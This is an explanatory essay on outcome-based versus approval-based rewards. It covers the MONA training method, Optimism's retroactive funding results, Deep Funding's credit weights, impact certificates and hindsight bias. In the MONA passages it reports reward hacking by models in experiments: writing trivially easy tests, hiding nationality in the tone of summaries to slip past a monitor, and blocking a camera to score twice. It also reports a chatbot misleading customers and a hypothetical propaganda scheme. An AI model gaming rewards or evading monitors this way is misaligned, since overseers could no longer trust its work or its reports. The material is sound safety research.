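In one of the team's tests, a model first writes ten tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Another model scores the tests for correctness, which counts for a tenth as much as the share of the tests that the program passes. The model can therefore cheat by writing tests that are correct but too easy. Some made-up scores show the difference:

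| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary total | What MONA counts when the model writes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they lead to a higher total, while MONA favours the varied ones by only 0.01. Both methods use the same scores, but MONA doesn't pass the reward for the program back to the choice of tests.

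Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked what would happen if both sets of tests scored the same, in which case MONA would give the model no reason to prefer either. Lindner, one of the method's developers, replied that the model would start with no particular inclination to cheat. He also thought the scoring model probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try a scorer without that preference. The overseer therefore needs to rate the honest first step at least slightly higher, though it doesn't need to recognise the cheating.

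### Three tests

The programming test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, and 649 training problems. The model was already so good at such problems that the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it had learned to cheat. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged.

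The model trained with MONA simply sorted the list. It earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the loan test, the same kind of model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The team invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

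MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary training went well beyond it. The monitor rarely flagged either model. When the team switched only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same. The ordinary model had been hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and more doubtfully for an English one.

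The team once reversed the penalty by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. This suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide nationality. The team suspects the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training began.

The last test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score once. But the agent can use one box to block the camera's view, and then push both boxes in. The overseer's approval came from a calculation of how well a correctly behaved agent would do from each position. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data the team released:

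| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath did not repeat this training at full length, so these figures confirm the team's report but are not an independent replication. In another run, the team started with an agent that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating. This suggests the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

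A fourth test, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it didn't, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent. Lindner told Filan that the biggest gap in the work was the lack of a realistic demonstration. The team had built the successful tests to make cheating easy to find.

### When outcomes leak into the approval

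MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variation on the loan test, the team gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which was not trained further, and let it decide on the loan. They used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The training was as short-sighted as before, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it.

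*MONA* ranks several sources of approval by safety. One of the safest is an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what follows. A prediction market is riskier because its traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. Letting the agent finish the task in a simulator is riskier still, and with a perfect simulator it gives nearly the same incentives as ordinary training.

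Hindsight simulation is towards the risky end of this list, and *MONA* presents the failure in the loan test as a warning against it. The warning applies only partly to the television experiments. The outcome in the loan test was a bad measure because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Customers in the television experiments learned whether they had got what they asked for, which is close to what anyone would want an adviser to achieve. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust the measured outcome.

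According to Filan, the overseers most at risk of approving a dishonest plan are those who can foresee its high score but not the dishonesty behind it. For example, an overseer might be able to tell that a new company structure will produce large profits but not that the profits will come from fraud. An overseer who foresees neither the score nor the dishonesty has no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thought a person who imagines the consequences step by step was unlikely to foresee the profits and miss the fraud, but agreed that a prediction market could.

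### Persuasive plans

Approval still relies on foresight, so it has the weaknesses that led other researchers to wait for outcomes. An overseer who doesn't know that a chemical is toxic will approve a plan to use it. Reviewers who overrated AI-written research ideas at the proposal stage would have rewarded the wrong ones.

The agent can also try to make a step look better than it is. *MONA* proves that the method removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards but leaves its incentive to influence the current approval. Asking the agent to explain its plan may help the overseer, but it also gives the agent a chance to be persuasive.

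Lindner said that RLHF, as developers usually practise it, is in a sense already MONA. The television chatbot that learned from immediate ratings to mislead its customers therefore had much the kind of training that this camp recommends. MONA's developers accept that their method doesn't prevent such flattery, because it takes only a single step.

Supporters of this view argue that single-step cheating is easier to find and fix. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test case and returned its stored answer. Such programs are long, so a small penalty for every character discouraged them. No equally simple penalty exists for a misleading business plan.

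Lindner also argues more generally that an agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten. It also has less opportunity to lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation, where people tend to trust the numbers over their own understanding. This is plausible, but none of the tests measured how much easier single-step cheating is to catch.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may not rule out long-term schemes. In the version that Filan recounts, an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book and approves the paragraph because the book will sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that a scheming agent could earn high approval, but he thought training was unlikely to produce one because the early steps of a scheme would usually look odd and earn less approval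 than ordinary work.

### What the method gives up

Agents trained with MONA earned less reward than ordinarily trained agents in all three experiments, but only because they didn't write easy tests, use nationality or move the second box, none of which the designers wanted. The experiments therefore can't show how much useful performance MONA would lose on a task where surprising strategies are sometimes good.

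The usual example of a good surprise is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* says it would have been difficult or impossible to learn with the paper's method, because the overseers would not have foreseen its value.

An agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an expert can't find the best move but can accurately estimate how well they would do after any move someone shows them. *MONA* proves that an agent that always picks the move with the highest estimate will do at least as well as the expert. Lindner's everyday example is research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent even though he would never have thought of it.

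Filan suggests measuring how much this approach limits performance by training a Go program on approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur. The experiment would show how far an agent can surpass its overseer in a game where the outcome is beyond dispute.

Developers can also compromise by counting rewards from several steps ahead during training. In Camera Dropbox, counting rewards from further ahead made the agent better at the task when the overseer's approval was unreliable, but more likely to block the camera. Lindner would choose the longest step in which an agent couldn't do irreparable harm, perhaps an hour of research before each review instead of a day. In January 2025 his team did not recommend MONA for existing systems, since closer monitoring was enough for the risks at the time.

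### Letting outcomes train the judges

Ought suggested a compromise for an AI that gives business advice. A supervisor lists plans that look about equally good, and a forecast of long-term results is used to choose between them. Another possibility is to use outcomes to train or select the judges, who then reward the actor.

For example, an electricity company has records of 20 maintenance plans for its grid. Before the company carried them out, two engineers, Mara and Tom, each estimated the chance that a plan would reduce blackouts. Eleven of the plans did. The company gives each engineer a Brier score, on which lower is better:

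| Engineer | Forecasts | Plans that worked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 80% for ten plans, 30% for the other ten | 8 of the first ten, 3 of the others | 0.185 |
| Tom | 90% for all 20 plans | 11 of 20 | 0.370 |

Tom would have done better by answering 50% every time. The company puts Mara in charge of rating plans from a new AI system. If she gives a plan an 80% chance of working, the system receives a reward of 0.8 that week, and it doesn't change when the blackout figures arrive.

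Rewarding the plan instead of the result lets the AI system learn without waiting for winter. A mild winter doesn't make its bad plans look good, and it has nothing to gain from tampering with the blackout figures. Tom's overconfidence no longer affects its training.

But Mara earned her score on plans by people who were not trained on her ratings. The AI system will learn to produce whatever she overrates, so the plans she rates at 80% may soon work only half the time. The company can discover and correct her errors only after the winters have passed, and by then the system may have trained on thousands of her ratings.

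The records will also become one-sided. If the company carries out only the plans that Mara likes, it never learns whether she was wrong about the others. It could try some rejected plans at random, but few companies would want to do that with a power grid.

A harder problem is that Mara's score measures how well she predicts the recorded outcome. Suppose a plan reduces recorded blackouts by counting some of them as maintenance. A forecaster who expects the figures to fall will score well by rating the plan highly, even if she doesn't know why. Choosing judges by their forecasts could therefore select the kind of overseer that Filan worries about. The company could require Mara to explain how a plan will work before she approves it, but it would then lose good plans that nobody can explain.

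Heath ran a small experiment that comes close to this arrangement. He replaced the calculated approval in Camera Dropbox with two simple models trained on sample games. One predicted whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to cheating. The agent's reward was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval.

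That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original training. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made the agent competent or taught it to fool the two models.

Impact certificates can divide the roles in a similar way. An investor paid the founder of the Maryland rationality course because the plan looked good, and the investor's return depended on the result. If such markets work, investors who choose badly lose money and influence. But investors learn to predict what the final funder will pay, which may differ from how much good a project does.

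## How much of an outcome belongs to one actor

A funder that wants to pay for the good a project does has to separate that good from what other people's work achieved. Suppose one programmer writes a library (a package of reusable code) and another builds an app on it. The app can't run without the library, the library is useless without an app, and together they are worth 100 to their users.

If one programmer writes a library and another writes an app that depends on it, the two together might be worth 100 and either alone worth 0. Under counterfactual credit, each programmer earns the value that would be lost without their work. Each therefore earns 100, and the funder owes 200 for something worth 100.

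A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. If a library and an app are worth 100 together but nothing apart, whichever joins second adds the full 100, so each one's share is 50. The shares always add up to the total value, however many contributors there are.

Counterfactual credit is what a funder would lose if one person dropped out and the other stayed. If the library's author is about to quit and the app already exists, it could be worth paying her up to 100 to carry on. But if the funder applied that reasoning to each programmer separately, and each needed 90 to do the work, it would spend 180 to get 100. The Shapley value instead divides what they produced together. A retroactive funder with a fixed pool of 100 can't pay both programmers 100, so it needs a rule for dividing the pool.

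Scaling the counterfactual credits down to fit the pool works here, but it can give strange results. Suppose a third programmer has written another library that does the same job. If either library disappeared, the app could use the other, so both libraries have a counterfactual impact of 0 and the app's author gets the whole pool. The Shapley value, averaged over the six possible orders, gives about 17 to each library and 67 to the app. The libraries get a share because the app needed one of them, though a funder might reasonably object to paying for a spare.

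Neither rule takes costs into account. If the original library cost 60 to write and the app cost 20, the pair was worth making. But an equal split leaves the library's author 10 short, and she wouldn't have started if she had expected that split.

The Shapley value also requires an estimate of what every possible group of contributors would have achieved. Thirty projects form more than a billion groups, and only one group's result can be observed. Even counterfactual credit requires an estimate of what would have happened without the actor, which nobody observed.

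### What Optimism's payments changed

Optimism had the same difficulty judging its own programme, since its network might have grown without the payments. The clearest field evidence comes from Season 7, in 2025, when Optimism used a formula to set monthly payments to builders. Open Source Observer and the Optimism Foundation examined each of the season's programmes, according to Optimism's official summary, *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings*.

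An analysis of application builders in Optimism's reward programme compared January, the month before the programme started, with June. By the start of July, Optimism had awarded 6.6 million OP tokens to 200 of 325 applicants. The value that users held in applicants' contracts had risen by $800 million, or 21%, but the exchange Uniswap and the lending service Morpho had together attracted more than $1 billion. Without those two, the value in funded projects fell by $235 million. Among the 100 projects that received the most money, transactions rose at 46 and fell at 43.

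Some of the growth also seems to have come from neighbouring projects. Across all the networks built with Optimism's software, the value in contracts rose by only $417 million, so unfunded projects must have lost nearly $400 million. Optimism compares better with Arbitrum, a rival network that lost $580 million over the same months, but the two networks differed in many ways besides these payments.

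The analysts acknowledged other explanations. The formula was public, so teams that expected to score well were more likely to apply. Many builders received other grants at the same time, including some intended to attract deposits. Six months was also a short time to see whether the payments had drawn new projects to the network.

Interviews with dozens of builders gave more direct evidence. Growing teams often said the money had been decisive in letting them hire people or concentrate on their best ideas. Mature projects generally said it had not changed their plans, and the analysts gave Morpho as an example. Morpho, one of the two projects behind the increase, would therefore probably have followed much the same plans without the reward. The money could still have helped, because mature teams often used their tokens to attract deposits. Teams hoping for more payments also have a reason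 to say the payments matter.

The analysts calculated that the programme had slightly more than broken even, because Optimism earned 3,177 ETH (Ethereum's currency) over six months and paid application builders the equivalent of 2,713 ETH. But their calculation counts the network's entire income, much of which it would have earned anyway. Income was slightly lower than in the fourth round, and the ratio of income to payments improved only because the payments were worth less than half as much.

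The analysts proposed paying a random half of the projects that barely qualified and tracking both halves to get a cleaner estimate. If the paid projects grew by 15% and the others by 10%, the payments would appear to have added five percentage points. This result would apply to borderline projects, but not to one as large as Uniswap. It would also measure the effect of receiving a reward, while the case for retroactive funding depends mainly on the effect of expecting one. To test that, Optimism would have to tell a random group of builders in advance that they could qualify, then compare what they built with what the excluded builders built.

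An earlier study shows why an ordinary comparison group isn't enough. In *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, Cervone found that the number of full-time developers grew by 13.9% over a year at 315 projects from the third round and shrank by 0.4% at 852 projects that had never received retroactive funding. But it grew by 18% at the 176 projects applying for the first time in the fourth round, which had not yet received anything. Growing projects may be more likely to apply.

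The publication of code is easier to attribute, because the fourth round required it of applicants. More than 50 projects published their code in order to apply, including some that had been running for months or years with it hidden. Cervone couldn't tell whether they would keep it public afterwards.

The companion study on developer tools estimated the value of what Optimism had funded. By the start of July, 97 of 242 applicants had shared another 6.6 million OP. The analysts estimated that rebuilding all the funded tools would cost about $27 million if it were done once, and $862 million if every application had to build its own set. They attributed 12% of the larger figure, or $103 million, to Optimism, because on average 12% of the projects using each tool belonged to Optimism's builders. The estimates differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about what developers would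 have done without the tools, especially whether they would have shared the replacements.

One maintainer told the analysts that without the OP they wouldn't have worked on their tool that year. Funders need this kind of counterfactual evidence, but this example covers only one tool and relies on the maintainer's own account.

The two studies also risk counting the same value twice. Funded applications were involved in about 42% of the networks' transactions, and projects that used funded tools were involved in about 45%. Many of these were probably the same transactions, so the two programmes shouldn't both get full credit for them.

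*S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* called the return on retroactive funding "unclear" and attribution a "thorny issue". It also noted that none of the season's evaluations included the cost of running the programmes.

Optimism then cut the budget. In *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, Optimism's Budget Board first suggested 87 million OP for a year, then 20 million for the next season alone, and finally recommended at most 5 million, down 69% from Season 7's 16 million. At least 3.65 million would go to developer tools, leaving up to 1.35 million for applications and the network's underlying software. In its first draft, the board had rated the programme's effectiveness neutral, partly because causation was hard to prove.

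The board also cited difficult market conditions, so the cut was only partly a response to the evidence. In the discussion under the proposal, GFX Labs, a participant in Optimism's governance, argued that supporters should have to show that retroactive funding was better than destroying the tokens. That is hard to show without a control group, but Optimism had already run several rounds without creating one.

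### Models propose and jurors check

Ethereum's Deep Funding project tries to divide credit among the software projects that Ethereum depends on. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a map of these projects with a weight on each link. The weights at each level add up to 1, so a project with a weight of 0.1 deserves 10% of the credit at that level. A separate originality score sets how much of that share the project keeps and how much it passes on to the software it uses. For example, the Brave browser might score only 0.2 because it builds on Google's Chromium code.

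*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a report on a $350,000 round run with Gitcoin, gives the example of the go-ethereum program. With a weight of 0.1 and an originality score of 0.8, go-ethereum would receive $35,000, keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000. Like the Shapley value, this method divides a fixed total without paying twice for the same contribution. But it doesn't average contributions over all orders of arrival, so the accuracy of the weights depends on the judgements used to set them.

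For the lower levels, the organisers asked each project's maintainers to judge the software it depended on. This went badly at first because the lists mixed essential libraries with formatting tools and other minor items. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg describes a replacement in which an AI system examines how a project uses each piece of software and proposes weights for the maintainer to correct. The system's criteria include what would break if the software disappeared and how hard it would be to replace. These two criteria can suggest different weights, since losing a library might stop an app immediately even if rewriting it would take only a week.

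Several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important items in nearly every case. They typically corrected four to seven entries. One argued for giving two items much more weight because of their role in planned work that the AI had no information about. Almost all of these judgements came from sessions where an organiser sat or talked with the maintainer, so the method still took a lot of human time.

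At the top level, AI developers submit models that generate proposed weights for every project, and human jurors compare a sample of pairs of projects. A juror chooses the more valuable project and says how many times more valuable it is. In the trial run, 30 entries competed to match about 700 comparisons covering 45 projects, and the organisers divided the money according to the winning model's weights.

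The organisers also set up a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell claims that pay out according to the jurors' eventual weights. Yeung and colleagues suggest not telling traders which originality scores and lower-level weights the jurors will check, which gives traders a reason to price all of them carefully. Of the ten model builders who received money to trade with in the trial, five made a profit and three made a small loss.

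The jurors often disagreed. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's core projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the more varied software further down the map, they agreed 89% of the time. The 63% figure comes from only 60 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and the 89% figure comes from only 28.

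Jurors had even more trouble with amounts. Niemerg reports that the median juror rated the project they preferred five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. When the organisers combined this with the other comparisons, Solidity received about a quarter of the money.

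For the Gitcoin round, Niemerg gave jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI recommendation for each comparison. Jurors liked the summaries, but the recommendations may make their answers a weaker check on the models, because jurors who see a model's answer first are likely to agree with models more often. Only about 20 people completed the whole process.

In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, contestants describe how they tried to match the jurors' weights. One ranked projects by how heavily other projects depended on them and found a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the jury's weights. The jurors had favoured programs that people run directly, such as go-ethereum, over the libraries those programs depend on. Nobody has an independent measure of each project's contribution that could show whether the jurors were right or overlooked the less visible work.

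Another contestant reached first place on the public leaderboard in June 2026 by copying the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects, which the organisers had released, and giving the other 48 almost nothing. A high public score was therefore no evidence of insight into the projects. Copying the weights might not win the contest, because the final ranking was to include judgements that the organisers had held back.

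Yeung and colleagues expect the market to reduce the effect of jurors' errors, because traders who can't predict a jury's bias should bet on a project's true value. But once past comparisons are public, a model can also learn the bias. If jurors consistently overrate famous projects, a profitable model will overrate them as well.

### One score for a long attempt

Training a language model can involve a similar problem. The model may take many steps before it receives a single score, and the algorithm has to determine which steps deserve credit. Suppose a model must find a company's sales figures and calculate how fast they grew. It scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and a right answer requires both the right document and the right calculation.

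As in the forecasting experiments, the algorithm subtracts the average score of several attempts from each one. It then applies the result to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, in that attempt:

| Attempt | Document | Calculation | Score | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | 0 | −0.25 |
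| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.25 |

Any pointless remark in the first attempt also gets +0.75. The second attempt found the right document, but the calculation went wrong, so training makes that search less likely.

These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. In the table, tokens spent finding the right document get +0.75 once and −0.25 once, averaging +0.25. Tokens that led to the wrong document average −0.25. Training therefore makes finding the right document more likely, even though nobody scored the search. A remark that has nothing to do with success will appear in both good and bad attempts, so its average will be close to zero.

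Training doesn't divide a fixed pool of reward, so every token can receive the full +0.75. Averaged over many attempts, this credit measures how much a choice improves the result, given how well the model usually handles the other steps. If the model always got the calculation right, finding the right document would receive an average credit of +0.5. Optimism can't calculate such an average because it can't repeat the first half of 2025.

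Subtracting the average removes luck that all the attempts share, but not luck that affects only one of them, such as a website failing at the wrong moment.

A single score at the end works well when attempts take little time and compute, the model sometimes succeeds, and the useful steps vary from one attempt to the next. If the model always performs an unnecessary check after finding the right document, the score can't show which step helped, and training will reinforce both. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing, even from the good steps.

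Chance associations are a bigger problem when there are few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds once on each of ten questions, and a harmless habit appears in half of all its attempts. The habit has about an 11% chance of appearing in at least eight of the ten successes or in no more than two. With 50 such habits, five or six would look helpful or harmful by accident. These false signals would mostly fade over thousands of questions, but a model that spends a week on each task may never attempt that many.

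Developers can test a step by restarting an attempt from the middle, as Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes did with their simulated food wholesaler. For example, they could stop a 50-step task at step 30 and let the model continue ten times with each of two choices. If seven attempts succeed after the first choice and four after the second, the first appears to raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, though ten runs are too few to be sure. Testing every step this way would take 1,000 runs for one task.

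Comparing decisions by repeating them also requires a situation that developers can restore exactly. A hospital can't return a patient to the same morning and try another drug, so the sepsis researchers used a model's estimates instead. Such a model can assign credit to individual decisions without repeating them. But doctors may give a drug mostly to patients who are already healthier. If the estimates attribute those patients' better outcomes to the drug, the language model will get credit for choosing the wrong drug.

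## Whether lucky gambles are paid like good decisions

An actor can deserve all the credit for a good result and still have made a bad decision. Suppose a team wants to release a foreign wasp that preys on a crop pest. There is an even chance that the wasp will save farmers $10 million, and an even chance that it will attack pollinating insects and cost them $20 million. On average, the release does harm:

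0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $20 million = −$5 million

An impact certificate for the release would still be worth buying. If the wasp helps, a retroactive funder pays $10 million for the certificate. If it does harm, nobody wants the certificate and its price is zero:

0.5 × $10 million + 0.5 × $0 = $5 million

If the release costs $2 million, investors who pay for it can expect a profit of $3 million. They share in the good outcome but not in the farmers' losses.

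Ofer Givoli and Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), though they thought Ryan Carey had probably noticed the problem first. The certificate can sell at a high price even if everyone agrees that the project is harmful on average. Traders who bet on falling prices wouldn't correct this, because the certificate's value can't drop below zero. If a certificate has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worthless, its fair price is $100,000. Anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average, however much harm the project might do.

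Givoli and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on catastrophic risks, such as experiments in virology or AI, where a project that might prevent a disaster might also cause one. They also applied the argument to creating impact markets. People who expect to sell the credit for a successful market lose little if it turns out to be harmful, so Givoli and Cotton-Barratt recommended that funders pay for such work only in advance.

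Some readers replied that ordinary companies have the same problem. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and governments allow this because they want people to start businesses. One commenter under the post answered that a bad business usually stops growing and the people it harms can sue, whereas wasps go on spreading after the project has run out of money.

A reckless donor can also fund a harmful project today, but has to believe that the project is good, whereas an investor only has to believe that it might turn out well.

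Impact Markets replied that prizes have long rewarded results without routinely causing catastrophes. It also doubted that investors would invest much in projects that the main funders hadn't said they wanted. The certificate trials so far don't settle the matter, because they mostly involved essays, courses and forecasting projects that could do little damage.

### Paying for what a project was worth at the start

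Dawn Drescher, a member of the Impact Markets team, proposed that funders pay for "attributed impact". The funder estimates a project's expected value when it began and its value once the results are known, then pays no more than the lower of the two. The wasp release had an expected value of −$5 million at the start, so the funder pays nothing for its certificate even if the wasps save the harvest.

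This rule removes the incentive to release the wasps, but it also takes most of the reward away from good long shots. The table compares it with two other rules, using made-up projects and amounts in millions of dollars. The last three columns give the average price investors could expect.

| Possible results | Expected value at the start | Pay for the outcome | Pay the lower figure | Pay for the outcome if the starting value was positive |
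|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of +10 or −20 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of +10 or −9 | +0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| One chance in ten of +100, otherwise 0 | +10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Certificates are supposed to encourage projects like the one in the bottom row. Under Drescher's rule, its investors receive $10 million if it succeeds, which happens one time in ten, so they wouldn't fund it if it cost more than $1 million. The rule in the last column restores their full reward, but it also gives the project in the middle row an expected price of $5 million, ten times what it is worth.

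A funder could avoid both problems by paying the starting value whatever happened. Luck would then make no difference, but the funder would have to judge a project's prospects just as an ordinary grant-maker does, only later.

In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander accepts that asking funders to weigh the original risks gives up part of the benefit of certificates. He thinks it may still be easier to see that a plan could do great harm than to predict whether it will work. This seems right for the wasps, since a biologist could list the insects they might attack. Givoli disagrees about catastrophic risks. He thinks that for these, usually nobody can reliably tell whether a project was a good idea.

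The rule also fails if some funders ignore it, because a certificate's price depends on what the most generous future buyer will pay. Givoli used OpenAI as a hypothetical example, without claiming that it was harmful. In the example, everyone expected OpenAI to do harm on average when it was founded, but investors saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for its certificate. The certificate would still have been worth about $100 million.

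### Judging a gamble after seeing the result

To apply Drescher's rule, a funder who knows that the wasps worked has to estimate how likely that was beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people much the same task in 1975, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). The participants read short accounts of real events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result, and told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

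Without a reported result, people gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory. Those who believed the British had won gave them 57.2%. The false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons across all the events, people gave a higher probability to the outcome they believed had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

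In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result. They still rated it an average of 9.2 points more probable than people who didn't know it. When he asked a third group to guess how students who didn't know the result had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. Telling funders to ignore what they know about an outcome is therefore unlikely to help much.

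A bias of this size wouldn't make the wasp project look beneficial. If the funder remembers a 50% chance of success as 59%, the project's expected value seems to be about −$2.3 million instead of −$5 million. But if the possible loss were $11 million instead of $20 million, the same mistake would make an expected loss of $0.5 million look like an expected gain of about $1.4 million. Investors who anticipated this could profit from projects that were slightly harmful on average.

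FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures among later attempts to repeat these experiments. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. This is encouraging for the hypothesis because the second experiment is the closest to a funder's task. But one of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original finding was hard to reproduce, so the figure of nine or ten points is only a rough guide.

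A funder who remembers the odds correctly can still reward a lucky winner too generously. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so a bad result was no evidence of an oversight. They still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the result was good.

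In the first of the five studies, 20 people rated a set of medical decisions, some of which differed only in who decided and what happened. *Outcome Bias*, the supplement to a later replication, lists the average ratings, on a scale where higher numbers meant better decisions:

| Who decided | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The result changed the physician's rating much more than the patient's. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the study had only 20 people, but the replication, with a sample of 692, found a bias in the same direction. It is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, and it counts as a success.

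Outcome bias matters less when a funder openly pays for results, without claiming to judge decisions, than when it also uses past results to decide whom to trust. A founder whose sensible project failed through bad luck will look less competent than one whose reckless project succeeded, and may find it harder to raise money for the next project.

One way to reduce both biases is to record forecasts before anyone knows the result. The economist Phil Trammell suggested opening a prediction market when a project begins, so that a funder can later look up what people expected at the time. In the wasp example, the market price would have implied a 50% chance of success, and the funder could use that estimate from the early traders instead of reconstructing one in hindsight.

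### Making investors pay for harm

Investors would have less reason to gamble if they could lose more than the cost of the project. A proposal in the discussion of Givoli and Cotton-Barratt's post would have them pay a deposit, which the funder destroys if the project does harm and returns otherwise. A deposit of $6 million would reduce the investors' expected profit on the wasps from $3 million to zero. A deposit of $20 million would match the farmers' possible loss, so investors would lose money on average whenever the project did more harm than good.

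But someone has to set the deposit before the project begins, so they must estimate how much damage the project could do. Requiring the same deposit for every project would avoid this, but the amount would be too small for a dangerous experiment or too large for a harmless one. For example, the founder who raised $300 for his rationality course at the University of Maryland almost certainly couldn't have set aside $20 million.

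The founder can spread the cost by buying insurance that covers all the harm the project might do. The insurer judges the risk beforehand, and a trusted board works out the actual damage afterwards. A fair premium for the wasps would be half of $20 million, or $10 million, which is more than the certificate is worth. An insurer would lose its own money if it set the premium too low, so it has a better reason to be careful than a committee that risks nothing.

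The founder has to buy the policy at the start, because a policy bought after the wasps had proved harmless would cost almost nothing. This is awkward for people who don't expect to sell a certificate until their work has succeeded. Insurance also can't fully cover a disaster that costs more than the insurer owns, and a bad enough disaster might leave nobody alive to make a claim.

The operators of a market can instead refuse to list a dangerous project. Impact Markets could hide or delete any certificate on its website, and it offered to put Givoli and Cotton-Barratt on a committee to review certificates. Of all the replies, this one most openly brings back the need to judge projects in advance. Screeners don't have to predict which projects will succeed, but they do have to recognise the ones that might do serious harm. A founder they reject can also look for a less careful market.

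Banning a whole field, such as virology, requires only one such judgement, but it also excludes useful work. A member of the Impact Markets team thought an article on the future of nuclear war might be both the riskiest entry in its contest, because it could give someone ideas, and the most valuable. A ban would have prevented investors from profiting from any harm the article did, but it would also have given up any good the article might do.

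### Luck in training

A developer who trains a model chooses the reward, and so can make the penalty for a bad outcome as large as the harm requires. For instance, an unsuitable purchase counts as −1 on the scale from the television experiments. If a chatbot recommends a television that has a 40% chance of suiting the customer, and the customer always buys it, the average reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Training would favour recommending nothing, which scores 0.

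If unsuitable purchases had counted as 0, the same recommendation would have scored +0.4 on average, and training would have favoured the gamble. Developers can recreate the problem with certificates by giving every kind of failure the same score. A programming agent that scores 1 for a working program and 0 for anything else gets the same score for deleting a customer's database as for giving up. Subtracting the average score of a group of attempts doesn't help, because the two failures still get equal scores.

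A developer can also average over far more cases than a funder will see. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time, and one model forecasts 60% for each event while another forecasts 90%. On a single question, the overconfident model has a 60% chance of getting the better Brier score. Its chance of having the better average falls to about 17% over ten independent questions and to less than 0.1% over 100.

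A funder that sees only one or two projects from each founder can't rely on this. It might compare investors instead, since some will back dozens of projects, but even those investors will have shorter records than a model trained on thousands of questions.

### Disasters that never appear in the data

Negative rewards and long averages both fail when the harm is rare enough. Suppose an AI agent maintaining a power grid finds a shortcut that saves $1,000 per use, but one use in 10,000 causes a $20 million blackout. The blackouts cost an average of $2,000 per use, so the shortcut loses $1,000 per use overall.

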